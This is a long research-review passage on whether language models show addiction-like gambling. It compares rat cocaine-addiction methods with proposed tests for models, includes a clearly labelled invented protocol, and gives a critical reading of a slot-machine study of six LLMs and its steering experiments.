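Shanahan and his co-authors also doubt that there is an agent with views of its own behind the role. When an actor plays a drunk, we can contrast what the actor wants with what his character wants. If a language agent plays one character for months, and everything it does fits that character, there may be no separate wants to contrast with the character's. Someone who holds that desires are dispositions to act would then have little reason to deny that the agent has desires.

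Others deny that language models have mental states at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what language means. If they are right, a model that writes "I should stop" is not expressing a judgement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's use of theories of belief and desire is also open to objection, because philosophers developed those theories mainly for people and animals, whose behaviour is hard to explain without a mind. But developers train a language model to imitate what people have written, so we should expect it to behave as if it had a mind whether or not it does.

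That is a good reason to distrust fluent talk about cravings. It is a weaker objection to the party planner, whose conversations all served one goal and changed with the answers it received. But if the denial is correct, a model that gambles away its balance has a fault for its developers to repair, like the washing machine.

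## What would count as evidence of compulsion in a model?

Researchers can't ask a rat whether it wants to stop taking cocaine, so they had to work out which patterns of behaviour indicate impaired control. Their methods are useful for studying language models because, although a model can answer the question, its answer is hard to trust.

### How researchers recognise addiction in a rat

Since 1962, researchers have let rats press a lever to give themselves a drug through a tube into a vein. Belin-Rauscent, Fouyssac and colleagues (2015) say in *How preclinical models evolved to resemble the diagnostic criteria of drug addiction* that a couple of weeks of this is not enough to model addiction. It shows that the rat will work for the drug, which is also true of people who use cocaine occasionally without losing control.

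Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza set a stricter standard in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004). According to Oxford University Press' *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use*, their rats could take cocaine for about three months, much longer than in most studies, by poking their noses into a hole. During that time the researchers repeatedly ran three tests, each based on a diagnostic criterion for people:

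- Seeking the drug when it is unavailable. A cue signalled that no cocaine was on offer, and the researchers counted how often the rat tried anyway.
- Effort. Each dose cost more nose pokes than the last, until the rat gave up. The point at which it gave up is called the breaking point.
- Resistance to punishment. The rat received an electric shock to the feet along with the drug.

The researchers also took the cocaine away for five days, then gave each rat a dose and measured how hard it tried to get more. The 40% of rats that tried hardest had developed high scores on the three tests over the months, while the 40% that tried least had not.

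Belin-Rauscent and colleagues say that 15–20% of rats meet all three criteria, similar to the share in human populations. But this figure depends on the cut-off researchers choose for each test. *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a brain-imaging study, counted a rat as positive on a test if it scored above the 60th percentile of its group. *Sex-Specific patterns of vulnerability to alcohol addiction-like behaviors in rats* used the 66th. With a cut-off at the 60th percentile, about 40% of the rats will be positive on each test even if none is addicted.

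It is more informative that the same rats tend to be positive on all three. If the tests were unrelated, we would expect

$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

of the rats to pass all of them, or about 3 of the 43 in the imaging study. In fact 8 did. These rats had also taken about as much cocaine in total as the rats they were compared with, which met none of the criteria. So the amount a rat takes doesn't show whether its control is impaired, and the amount a model bets is probably no better as a measure.

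De Guglielmo, Carrette and colleagues (2024) tested more than 500 rats in the largest of these studies, *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*. They found that rising intake, effort and resistance to shock were correlated strongly enough to suggest a single underlying trait, while irritability during withdrawal varied separately. They classed about 80% of their rats as vulnerable, far more than 15–20%, because they included any rat that took more than eight doses an hour by the end of two weeks of six-hour sessions. Belin-Rauscent and colleagues cite contrary evidence that rats can increase their intake over a month of such sessions without developing addiction-like behaviour. They also report that some laboratories have failed to get the three-criteria method to work.

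De Guglielmo and colleagues also found that rats that took more cocaine before the shocks began took more during them, with a correlation of 0.58. Some apparent resistance to punishment may therefore reflect an already high rate of use, so a test that penalises a model for betting should compare its bets before and after the penalty begins.

Outcome devaluation, the test with spoiled food, is harder to run with a drug that goes straight into a vein. One solution uses two levers. Pressing the first gives the rat access to the second, which delivers cocaine when pressed. The researchers then stop the second lever from delivering cocaine and see whether the rat still presses the first. Rats with 10 to 15 days of training press the first lever less, but rats with 40 daily sessions press it as much as before, which suggests that the pressing has become a habit.

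A habit isn't necessarily a compulsion. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* explains that habits normally give way when an animal is punished, and connects compulsive use with habits that don't. Rats also seem able to become addicted without a drug-seeking habit. In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) made rats solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine. The rats couldn't rely on a fixed routine, but they still developed signs of addiction. A model that keeps betting for worthless winnings might therefore have only a habit, and stopping wouldn't rule out a compulsion.

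### When the rat has something else to do

Rats behave very differently if they have an attractive alternative. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats eight choices a day between a lever that delivered cocaine and one that gave them 20 seconds of access to saccharin-sweetened water. The rats tried each lever twice before choosing, so they knew what each one delivered. Ninety-four percent preferred the sweet water.

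Cocaine was still a reward for these animals, since rats learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing or plain water. But they still preferred saccharin when researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the level that causes convulsions, or delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds. Eleven rats had previously taken cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, during which their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. After ten days of choosing, none of them preferred cocaine.

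*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a way to measure the strength of such a preference. The researchers kept the requirement for cocaine at two lever presses and raised the requirement for sweet water to up to 16 times as many, until the rat switched to cocaine. The ratio of presses at which the rat chooses each reward equally often measures how much it values one relative to the other.

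Rats will give up drugs for company as well as for sugar. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), rats could choose between a drug and time with another rat, and they chose the other rat over heroin and methamphetamine. NIDA summarises the result in *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). The rats chose company whatever their score on tests based on the DSM-IV, even if they counted as addicted under the three criteria. The effect was weaker when the company was delayed or came with a punishment.

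According to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, Serge Ahmed, who worked on the saccharin study, has argued that experiments that offer no alternative to the drug may limit what researchers can learn about addiction. A rat in a bare cage may press for cocaine all day because it has nothing better to do. The rats in the choice experiments may still have been addicted, since people with addictions respond to alternatives too.

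A language model in a slot-machine game is in much the same position as the rat in the bare cage. It can bet or stop, and if it stops, there is nothing else to do. An experiment that also offered it a modestly paid task would be more informative, especially if the researchers varied the pay to find the amount at which the model switched.

### Four explanations without compulsion

Suppose a model has $60 left and keeps betting until it has nothing. There are at least four ways to explain this without a compulsion:

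- The model is obeying its prompt. An instruction to "win as much as you can" may sound like an instruction to keep playing, just as an employee might go on with a pointless task because the boss asked for it.
- The model lacks skill. It may have the odds wrong, lose track of its balance or believe that a win is due after several losses.
- The model is imitating human text. A long record of lost bets resembles the middle of a story about a ruined gambler, and the most probable next line may be another bet.
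- The model is following a strategy it learned in training. Developers often reward models for persisting with difficult tasks, and a general policy of trying again may pay off nearly everywhere except at a slot machine.

The last explanation overlaps with compulsion more than the others do, because people also learn their addictions. If a model drops the strategy as soon as it learns that persistence doesn't work here, it was applying a sensible rule in the wrong situation. If it persists despite having this information and judging that it should stop, the behaviour's origin in training doesn't make it less compulsive.

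Researchers who rule out one of the four explanations can easily be misled by another. Correcting the model's arithmetic doesn't stop it from imitating a gambler, since gamblers in stories often know the odds and bet anyway. Removing the instruction to win doesn't remove the persistence the model learned in training.

### Tests for a model

Each test below adapts an animal experiment or one of the philosophical accounts of lost control. The last column gives the explanation that a positive result would make less likely.

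| What researchers would do | What would suggest compulsion | What this would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Announce that the machine no longer pays, or that winnings are now worthless | The model keeps betting, although it can state the new rule | Ordinary pursuit of the winnings |
| Require more work for each bet, or tell the model to stop | It works harder for a bet than for other activities with the same return, and an order to stop has only a partial effect | Mild preference, or obedience to the prompt |
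| Ask for its judgement separately from its choice | It judges that it should stop, and bets | A mistake about the odds |
| Let it set its own limit, and keep the limit in view | It breaks this limit more often than limits in dull tasks | Forgetting, or poor rule-following in general |
| Offer a lock, for a fee, that ends the game at a chosen loss | It buys the lock only for games in which it would otherwise overspend | A settled preference for betting |
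| Reword the task and change the persona | The pattern survives | Imitation of gambling stories |
| Repeat the game over many sessions | Betting rises by more than it does when the model reads another player's record | Continuing a pattern in the text |
| Strengthen and suppress an internal state | Betting changes, but the model's estimates and judgement don't | A belief about the odds that causes the bets |

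Researchers who devalue the winnings should check that the model has registered the change. A rat that has never tasted the spoiled food has no reason to press the lever less, and a model may likewise keep playing because it missed one line in a long context. A simple check is to ask the model what the machine now pays.

One test of compulsion is to compare how much work a model will do for different activities. If it adds up 40 columns of figures for one more bet but only 10 for another activity with the same average return, something other than the return explains the difference. The test shouldn't require a model to ignore all incentives to stop, since hardly any addicted person would meet that standard, given how well vouchers for abstinence work. Nor does stopping when ordered to rule out compulsion. Developers train models to follow instructions, and that training may override a real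 compulsion, as a drinker may stay sober while his employer is watching.

To test whether a model's choice conflicts with its judgement, researchers can copy the conversation just before the choice, ask the model in one copy whether the player should bet, and let it act in the other. This is impossible with people. The two copies are identical up to that point, so an earlier shift in judgement can't explain a difference between the answer and the action. However, the question adds text to one copy, and a model may give a responsible-sounding answer to any question about gambling. Researchers should therefore vary the wording, and some versions should ask the model to justify a bet. Agolli's account also requires the judgement to have effects elsewhere, so researchers could check whether it affects, for example, the advice the model gives to the next player.

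A model has tried and failed to stop only if it had a limit, an easy way to keep to it, and an opportunity to do so. A stated intention to stop is not enough. If the model also says it will stop after 20 lines in a typing exercise and doesn't, it probably has trouble with limits in general.

The lock tests whether the model anticipates its own failure. A model that only likes to bet has no reason to pay for one. But a model might buy locks because it has learned that cautious choices earn approval, so researchers should also offer it a useless lock, for a game in which it never overspends. A model that buys both is probably being cautious. Declining the lock is only weak evidence against compulsion, since many addicted people never hand over their car keys or bank cards.

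The main test for imitation is to change how a task is described while keeping its payoffs the same. The task could be presented as a slot machine, a failing data transfer that costs credits to retry, or an abstract choice between options A and B. Williams points out that if a model's apparent mental states belong to a character it is playing, they should change when the character does. Researchers have found that states resembling beliefs and preferences do change in this way. If a pattern appeared only when the model played a gambler, it would be evidence about that character. It would be harder to dismiss if it also appeared in the default assistant, an accountant and a terse planning program.

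Rising bets are easy to misread because other things also change during a long game. By round 50, the model's balance is lower and its context is longer and contains 49 earlier bets. Researchers can reset the balance to its starting value and give another copy of the model the same 49 bets, labelled as a stranger's. If that copy bets as much, the model is probably continuing a pattern rather than responding to its own wins and losses. To study escalation over weeks, researchers would need an agent that keeps notes or is trained further.

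The internal test is the most demanding. Suppose researchers find a direction in the activations, steer along it with strength $\alpha$, and measure the model's rate of betting $b(\alpha)$ and its estimate of the chance of winning $p(\alpha)$. A motive that operates apart from the model's evaluation should give

$$\frac{db}{d\alpha} > 0 \qquad \text{while} \qquad \frac{dp}{d\alpha} \approx 0,$$

and the model should still judge that stopping is better. If $p$ rises too, the model may be betting more because it expects to win.

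Suppressing the direction matters as much as strengthening it. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in one model that could make it choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so a direction can evidently influence a choice without being what normally produces it.

No single test in the table would establish compulsion. A model that kept betting for worthless money, broke its own limits and judged each bet to be a mistake would be a much stronger case than one that did only one of these things, provided the pattern didn't depend on the casino setting.

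### Why asking the model settles little

A model's answer when asked whether it feels driven to bet would be weak evidence of compulsion, although asking would be much simpler. A "yes" may only imitate people's accounts of craving, and a model trained to answer that it has no feelings will probably answer "no" whatever is happening inside it.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Williams discusses a study in which Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations and asked which "made you more happy / less sad", allowing only A or B as an answer. The question presupposes that the model can be happy or sad, so it may prompt the model to play a character who can. A question such as "How strong is your urge to bet, from 1 to 7?" has the same problem unless the model can answer that it has no urge.

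Consistent answers are limited evidence because, although they show that something stable produces them, it could be a stable but false belief. Williams raises the possibility that all of a model's beliefs about its own pleasant and unpleasant states are wrong because it has no such states. Evidence from inside the model is also hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic, whose work Williams also reviews, found that a model used the same internal representations of emotion for itself, for the user and for characters in stories. If a representation of desperation becomes active while a model gambles, the model may be representing a desperate gambler rather than a state of its own.

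People's reports about their own addictions are unreliable too, but a clinician can compare a patient's account with bank statements, blood tests and what the family says. A model's reports would deserve more weight if they passed similar checks. Researchers could ask a model to predict whether it will break its limit in the next game, and ask a second model to make the same prediction from the same record. If the first model were consistently more accurate, it would seem to have some information about itself that the record doesn't contain, though this wouldn't show that it felt an urge.

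### An invented protocol

The following experiment and all its numbers are invented. The example shows how researchers could combine several of the tests under a rule they fix before seeing any results.

A language agent has managed a small library's book budget for several weeks, spending carefully and turning down poor offers, so its own conduct gives some evidence that it wants to protect the money. The researchers then give it access to a slot machine with the odds described earlier, under which a $10 bet loses $1 on average. In each round it can bet $10 from the budget, earn $1 by sorting catalogue cards, or leave. It plays 200 games of each of four versions:

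- Casino: the slot machine as described.
- Arithmetic: the same machine, with the correct average loss on display in every round.
- Data request: the same payoffs, described as paying to resubmit a failed request that sometimes earns a refund of three times the fee.
- Steady loss: a machine that takes exactly $1 each time and never pays out. The average loss is the same, but there are no wins, so betting here would suggest a general tendency to persist.

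At one random round in each game, the researchers make eleven copies of the conversation. Ten copies say whether the player should bet or stop, and the eleventh acts. The game counts as a conflict if at least nine of the ten say "stop" and the eleventh bets. Asking ten copies guards against chance. If the model were completely undecided, so that each copy was equally likely to say either, the probability that nine or more would say "stop" is

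$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The researchers also let the model set its own loss limits, and they suppress an internal direction that predicts betting. They will call the behaviour "compulsion-like" only if a model meets every condition in this table.

| Condition, fixed in advance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in at least 20% of casino games | 31% | 30% |
| Casino rate exceeds steady-loss rate, with the whole 95% interval above 10 points | 31% against 9% (14 to 30 points) | 30% against 8% (15 to 29 points) |
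| Arithmetic rate at least half the casino rate | 22% | 24% |
| Data-request rate at least half the casino rate | 6% (fails) | 21% |
| Breaks its own limits in at least 20% of games, and at least twice as often as in a dull task | 26% against 8% | 24% against 7% |
| Suppressing the direction at least halves casino conflicts | 31% to 12% | 30% to 11% |
| Meanwhile, its estimate of winning moves by at most 2 points | 30% to 30% | 30% to 29% |
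| Meanwhile, the share of "stop" answers moves by at most 5 points | 88% to 89% | 87% to 85% |

Model A fails the test for compulsion. It gave the correct odds, concluded that it should stop and broke its own limits, but mainly when the text was about gambling, so imitation is the simplest explanation. Without the data-request version for comparison, Model A would have looked like a strong case of compulsion.

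The rule would miss a compulsion that only casino cues set off, since even a human gambler wouldn't feel compelled to resubmit data requests. To look for such a compulsion, the researchers could remove all gambling words from the task, show Model A an unfamiliar symbol before each win, and then see whether the symbol alone made it bet more. Such an effect would be hard to attribute to stories about casinos. Until they found one, it would be reasonable to reject Model A as a case of compulsion, since we should expect a system trained on gambling stories to imitate them.

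Model B passes, so all four ordinary explanations are less likely for it. To find out whether the pattern lasts, the researchers would still have to follow Model B for weeks and see whether its betting grew.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, like the 60th percentile in the rat studies. But they are absolute, so every model could fall short of them, whereas a percentile always puts some rats above the line. Fixing the thresholds in advance also prevents the researchers from choosing ones that Model A happens to meet.

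### What the label adds

If a model passed all these tests, we could describe the results without the word "addiction", but some researchers think psychiatric terms would help. In 2018, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy proposed modelling harmful behaviour in AI systems as psychological disorders. In their paper on the Snake agents, Behzadan and colleagues gave two reasons for this approach. The first was that AI systems are becoming too complex to analyse easily, and psychiatry already has tools for describing disorders in complex systems. The second was that neuroscientists had already used reinforcement learning to model addiction and schizophrenia, so AI researchers could in turn borrow ideas from the study of such disorders.

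Nell Watson and Ali Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) catalogues 32 disorders of AI systems by analogy with human ones. One is "obsessive-computational disorder", their name for needlessly repetitive reasoning. They don't claim that machines suffer from mental illness.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already objected to this way of naming things in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that programmers gave their procedures names like UNDERSTAND and then believed, or let others believe, that the procedures understood. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling the procedure something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood anything. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program that could do far less than its name suggested.

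McDermott's remedy works well on the Snake experiment. If we call the seed item A and the "drug" item B, the finding is that agents ate about equal numbers of each and scored worse than agents for which item B was worthless. Few readers would think of addiction on reading this, because most of the resemblance came from the word "drug".

Medicine often names a condition before anyone knows its cause, and the name helps people to study it, which is a fair defence of psychiatric terms. Doctors could recognise addiction long before anyone measured dopamine. But such names were useful because the symptoms occurred together and helped to predict what would happen to the patient. A name for a single behaviour doesn't describe a group of symptoms or help to predict what will happen. If "obsessive-computational disorder" means only that a model repeats its reasoning, "repeats its reasoning" is just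 as informative and less likely to suggest that the model is anxious.

The label "addiction-like" is useful if it predicts something that a plainer description doesn't. The rat studies met this standard reasonably well, because Deroche-Gamonet and her colleagues found that their criteria strongly predicted relapse. But the label can also lead us to expect signs that aren't there. Withdrawal often makes addicted people irritable, yet irritability did not go together with the other signs in the rats that de Guglielmo and colleagues tested. We therefore shouldn't assume that a model with some signs of addiction has the rest.

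A similar test for models could compare two groups of language agents that have gambled equally often, where only the first group met the conditions for compulsion-like behaviour. All the agents keep their memories and spend the next hundred sessions on other work, with no slot machine available. Then each gets one free spin, which wins. How often the agents gambled in the past would predict the same response from both groups. If only the first group went back to heavy betting, the label "compulsion-like" would have helped predict which agents relapsed.

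## Do language models gamble as addicts do?

The most detailed search for addiction-like behaviour in language models is the slot-machine study by Lee and colleagues. Its first version appeared in September 2025, and the current version, which is considerably different, is a paper for NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The first version tracked how four models bet and combined three measures of their betting into an "irrationality index", which correlated strongly with bankruptcy. This correlation is unsurprising because the index rises when a model bets a large share of its money, and large bets make bankruptcy more likely whatever the reason for them.

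The current version reports the three measures separately, adds two models and two tasks, and tests several rival explanations. The researchers also claim less than they did in 2025, when they concluded that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". They now apply "addiction-like" only to the models' behavior.

### The games

Each game starts with $100 and a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time. Every bet is $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chooses its stake, from $5 up to its whole balance. The prompt shows the balance, the results of up to five recent rounds, and a note about any losing streak.

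The researchers tested this basic prompt with or without each of five extra sentences, which makes $2^5 = 32$ versions. One sentence tells the model to set itself a target amount and decide on that basis, another tells it to maximise its reward, a third hints at a hidden pattern, and the last two give the payout and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with every version under each of two betting rules. That makes 3,200 games per model and 19,200 for all six.

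What the models were told about the odds is not entirely clear. The basic prompt in the 2025 version stated the odds and asked for rational decisions, while the one in the current version does neither and sets the game in a casino. Both versions give identical figures for the four original models, so the games are presumably the same and the two descriptions can't both be right. The researchers have released the exact prompts with their code.

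In a second task, the model invests money instead of betting it. In each round, the two models with downloadable weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, chose between leaving with their money and three risky options: a 10% chance of getting back 9 times the investment, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three risky options lose 10% on average, so a model that prefers one of them must be responding to something other than the average return. Only these two models played a third task, a wheel of fortune whose odds the prompt describes in words. Like the slot machine, it returns an average of 90 cents on the dollar.

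### Measuring loss chasing

All three measures start from the share of its money that a model bets, $r_t = b_t / B_t$, where $b_t$ is the bet in round $t$ and $B_t$ is the balance before it. Betting aggression is the average of $r_t$ over a game. Extreme betting is the share of rounds in which $r_t$ is at least one half. Loss chasing is the proportional rise in $r$ after a losing round:

$$\frac{r_{t+1} - r_t}{r_t}.$$

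Suppose a model with $100 bets $20 and loses. If it bets $20 again, the share of its balance that it bets rises from $20/100 = 0.20$ to $20/80 = 0.25$, or by 25%. It would have to cut its bet to $16 to show no rise. If it bets $24 instead, the share rises to $24/80 = 0.30$, or by 50%, which looks like a gambler trying to win the money back, although the bet itself rose by only 20%. Even a model that can only bet $10 shows a rise of 11% after losing its first round, because its balance has shrunk to $90.

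The 2025 version used a simpler measure, the fraction of losses after which the next bet was larger in dollars. This is closer to what people mean by chasing, since it would count the $24 bet but not the second $20 bet. In that version, the models raised their bets after 7–10% of losing streaks and after 14.5–22% of winning streaks. Lee and colleagues point out that human gamblers also chase wins more than losses. But only loss chasing counts toward a diagnosis, and it involves coming back another day, which a model can't do in a game that it plays once and keeps no memory of.

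### What made the models go bankrupt

All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own stakes.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt with chosen stakes | Average rounds with chosen stakes | Average loss with chosen stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $7.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $27.00 |
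| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $16.99 |

The difference between the two bankruptcy columns is weaker evidence of loss of control than it looks. A model betting $10 at a time needs at least ten losing rounds to lose $100, and the models played between 1.8 and 9 rounds on average under that rule. A model that chooses its stake can lose everything at once, as Gemini did on its first bet in 320 of its 769 bankruptcies with chosen stakes. Those bets were reckless, but they don't show a failure to stop after a loss, because no loss came before them.

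To deal with this problem, Lee and colleagues ran a control in which both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum each time, and the other could bet less. With a $70 maximum and all five extra sentences in the prompt, letting the model choose its bet raised the bankruptcy rate from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini. This happened even though the models that could choose their bets staked much less per round, on average $21, $26 and $48 respectively. Across three models and four maximums, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in bankruptcy rates was above zero in ten of twelve comparisons.

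Some models avoided bankruptcy under the fixed-stake rule by not playing. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 18 of its 50 games when the stake was fixed at $70. But with the same $70 maximum, Gemini played every game under both rules and still went bankrupt three times as often when it could choose its stake, so not playing can't be the whole explanation. The prompt matters more, because with the basic prompt alone, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

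The researchers then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B a little more freedom in each of four conditions to find out which part of the freedom to choose matters.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Games with any bet | Bet again after the first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | 61% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model names a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
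| Model can change its stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| The same, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The jump from 5% to 85% is the most addiction-like result in the study. LLaMA went bankrupt by continuing to make moderate bets after losing, much as people with gambling problems often do. Leaving out the games without a bet hardly changes the contrast between the first and third conditions, which becomes about 3% against 88%. The wording may explain part of the jump, because a prompt that offers a choice of stake every round keeps presenting the model with another bet. The result also comes from one small model. In the investment task, being able to choose the stake mostly made games longer and didn't sharply raise bankruptcy, and the size of the maximum mattered more. With fixed stakes, raising the maximum from $10 to $70 increased bankruptcy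 from 5.8% to 46.5%.

### Setting a target and then moving it

In the investment task, the share of games that ended in bankruptcy rose from about 19% to about 36% when the prompt told the models to set themselves a target. Most of this increase came from the four models available only through a company's servers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16.1% to 49.5%, for example, while Gemma's barely changed, from 10.6% to 10.9%.

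A flaw in the scoring makes some of the GPT figures unreliable. Many GPT replies hit their length limit before giving a decision, and the program then counted the last option and amount they mentioned as the decision. The effect of the target instruction doesn't depend on those replies, because it also appears in Claude and Gemini, which always finished theirs. Their combined bankruptcy rate was 34–39% without the instruction and 53–57% with it.

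Models that had a target also tended to raise it during the game. By a strict count, which includes only amounts that the model explicitly called a goal or an aim, the four company-hosted models did this in 29–37% of games with the instruction and in almost none without it. The pattern is familiar among people who gamble. Someone plans to leave when she is $50 ahead, gets there, and decides to keep playing until she is $100 ahead.

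A target for winnings is different from a limit on losses, so this is not clearly a broken resolution. A model with $66 left and a target of $100 can reach it only by taking more risks, so betting again is consistent with its plan. Each round's prompt also repeated the target the model had set in the round before, which could easily read as a request for a new one.

### Inside two of the models

Lee and colleagues also looked for internal causes of the betting in Gemma and LLaMA. They first tested whether a model's activations contain information about how riskily it is about to bet. To make the activations easier to analyse, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They then removed the variation in betting aggression that the balance and round number could predict, and tried to predict the rest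 from the features. On the slot machine, the features accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in LLaMA.

That is a modest amount, but the record of the game doesn't seem to account for all of it. For Gemma, the record alone explained 14% of the variation in this kind of test, and adding the features raised this to 20%. With a fuller record of 65 variables, the features added either 4.4 percentage points or only 0.2, depending on how the researchers divided the data.

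Activations can predict risk without causing it, so the researchers turned their predictor into a direction and added it to the activations at six neighbouring layers. This changed the size of Gemma's bets no more than adding random directions did, so the direction seems to reflect risk without causing it.

A direction built from the models' own bets, classed as high or low for the balance and round, did affect betting. Adding one unit of this direction raised Gemma's average bet by about 4.6% of the balance. Removing the direction cut the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in LLaMA.

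The first direction probably failed because of the sparse features, not because of prediction in general. When the researchers fitted a predictor of the same quantity to the raw activations, the resulting direction did change Gemma's bets, from 3.4% of the balance at one strength to 20.6% at another. But they didn't compare that direction with random ones.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether directions carry over from one task to another. For ten combinations of a direction and a task on Gemma, they predicted which way the direction would move the behaviour, and decided beforehand that eight correct predictions would count as a pass. They got seven. All three misses were on the wheel of fortune, where Gemma already bet in 82% of rounds and had little room to bet more. That is a reasonable explanation, but researchers set a pass mark in advance so that they can't explain away a failure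 afterwards. On LLaMA, the directions for the investment task and the wheel moved behaviour the wrong way even on their own tasks.

One of the seven correct predictions fits poorly with the idea of a general urge to gamble. The direction that made Gemma bet more on the slot machine made it choose the risky investments less often, as the researchers had predicted from the angle between the two directions. A person with a strong appetite for risk would presumably want both the bigger bet and the riskier investment. Gemma seems to have at least two separate tendencies, one to stake more and one to pick long odds.

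Even the direction that works is hard to interpret. It was built to separate high bets from low ones, so it could represent optimism about winning or simply an intention to bet more. The researchers measured only the betting, not the model's estimate of its chances or its opinion about stopping, so they can't tell a compulsive motive from these. The most suggestive detail is that adding the direction raised Gemma's bets more after a loss than after a win, by about 1.2% of the balance for each unit. Something inside Gemma seems to make a loss affect the next bet, although this could also be a mistaken belief that a win is due.

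### How much does the prompt explain?

Much of the betting is a response to the prompt, whereas a drinker's craving doesn't usually depend on whether someone has just asked her to set a goal. When four of the models could choose their stakes, bankruptcy rose from 11.5% with none of the extra sentences in the prompt to 59% with all five. In a separate test with 50 decisions of each kind, Gemma stopped 64% of the time without the instruction to set a target and 6% of the time with it.

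Ignorance of the odds explains less. When prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning, bankruptcy rates were only about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than with other prompts that had the same number of extra sentences. A model could know both numbers without multiplying them, so the researchers also added an instruction saying that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value.

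The instruction reduced the average gap between chosen and fixed stakes from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. With chosen stakes, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to 0% for Gemma. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

LLaMA is the exception. Even when told that it should stop at once if it wanted to maximise expected value, it went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. LLaMA-3.1-8B is a small model, so this may reflect difficulty acting on instructions rather than compulsion. The instruction gave the researchers' view of what the model should do, and nobody asked a copy of the model whether the player ought to stop, so there is no evidence that it bet against its own judgement.

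The study's evidence is mixed on whether the models were imitating gamblers. The casino prompt may well have led them to draw on stories about gambling, but they also lost all their money in the investment task, which doesn't involve a casino. The researchers also showed models a worked example of either cautious or escalating play. The escalating example raised Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 21% to 52% when it chose its stakes, but made no clear difference to the other models. An error in the examples made the escalating one look more profitable than it should have, which may explain part of Gemini's response. LLaMA went bankrupt in about 82% of games with either example, so it apparently wasn't copying the example it was shown, though it could still have been drawing on its training data.

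*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Qwen, a Chinese model, the abstract of one of three meta-analyses, or no abstract, and then asked them to accept or reject a series of lotteries. Any difference between the groups would show that a text can change a model's choices about risk. Researchers could likewise have models read a description of gambling disorder, or of how professional gamblers manage their money, before they play the slot machine.

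The models' written replies while gambling can be misleading. Lee and colleagues searched them for phrases about winning money back and found that most models used such phrases more often when they chose their own stakes. But in one of the examples they list, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", then warned against it. A search for the word "recover" counts that warning as loss chasing. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked whether the search rules work.

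Since every game began with an empty history, the study couldn't show a lasting pattern either. Within a game, LLaMA's bets did grow as a share of its balance, and they grew more when it chose the stakes than when the stakes were fixed. But a shrinking balance contributes to this growth, and a few dozen rounds are hardly comparable to years of gambling.

### Other experiments on risk-taking

No independent team appears to have repeated the slot-machine study, and its six models were either small or already old when the current version came out. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which GPT-4.1 played slot machines in different personas without knowing the odds. Loss chasing is hard to judge when the odds are hidden, as one of the three machines shows. It pays double, and its chance of winning starts at 40% and rises by 5 percentage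 points with every loss, up to 80%. A bet breaks even on average after two losses, and after three it has a 55% chance of winning and an average profit of ten cents on the dollar. It therefore makes sense to raise the stake after a losing streak on this machine, and a model that doesn't know which machine it has could reasonably try the same.

*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Du, 2025) applies the term "gambling-like" to how models answer questions, even though this involves no bets. Du says a model chases losses if it gives a riskier answer after making an error, and defines risk as a weighted sum of how likely the answer is to be false, controversial or uncertain. Du proposes a training method that penalises wrong answers more heavily than usual and makes the model more cautious after recent mistakes.

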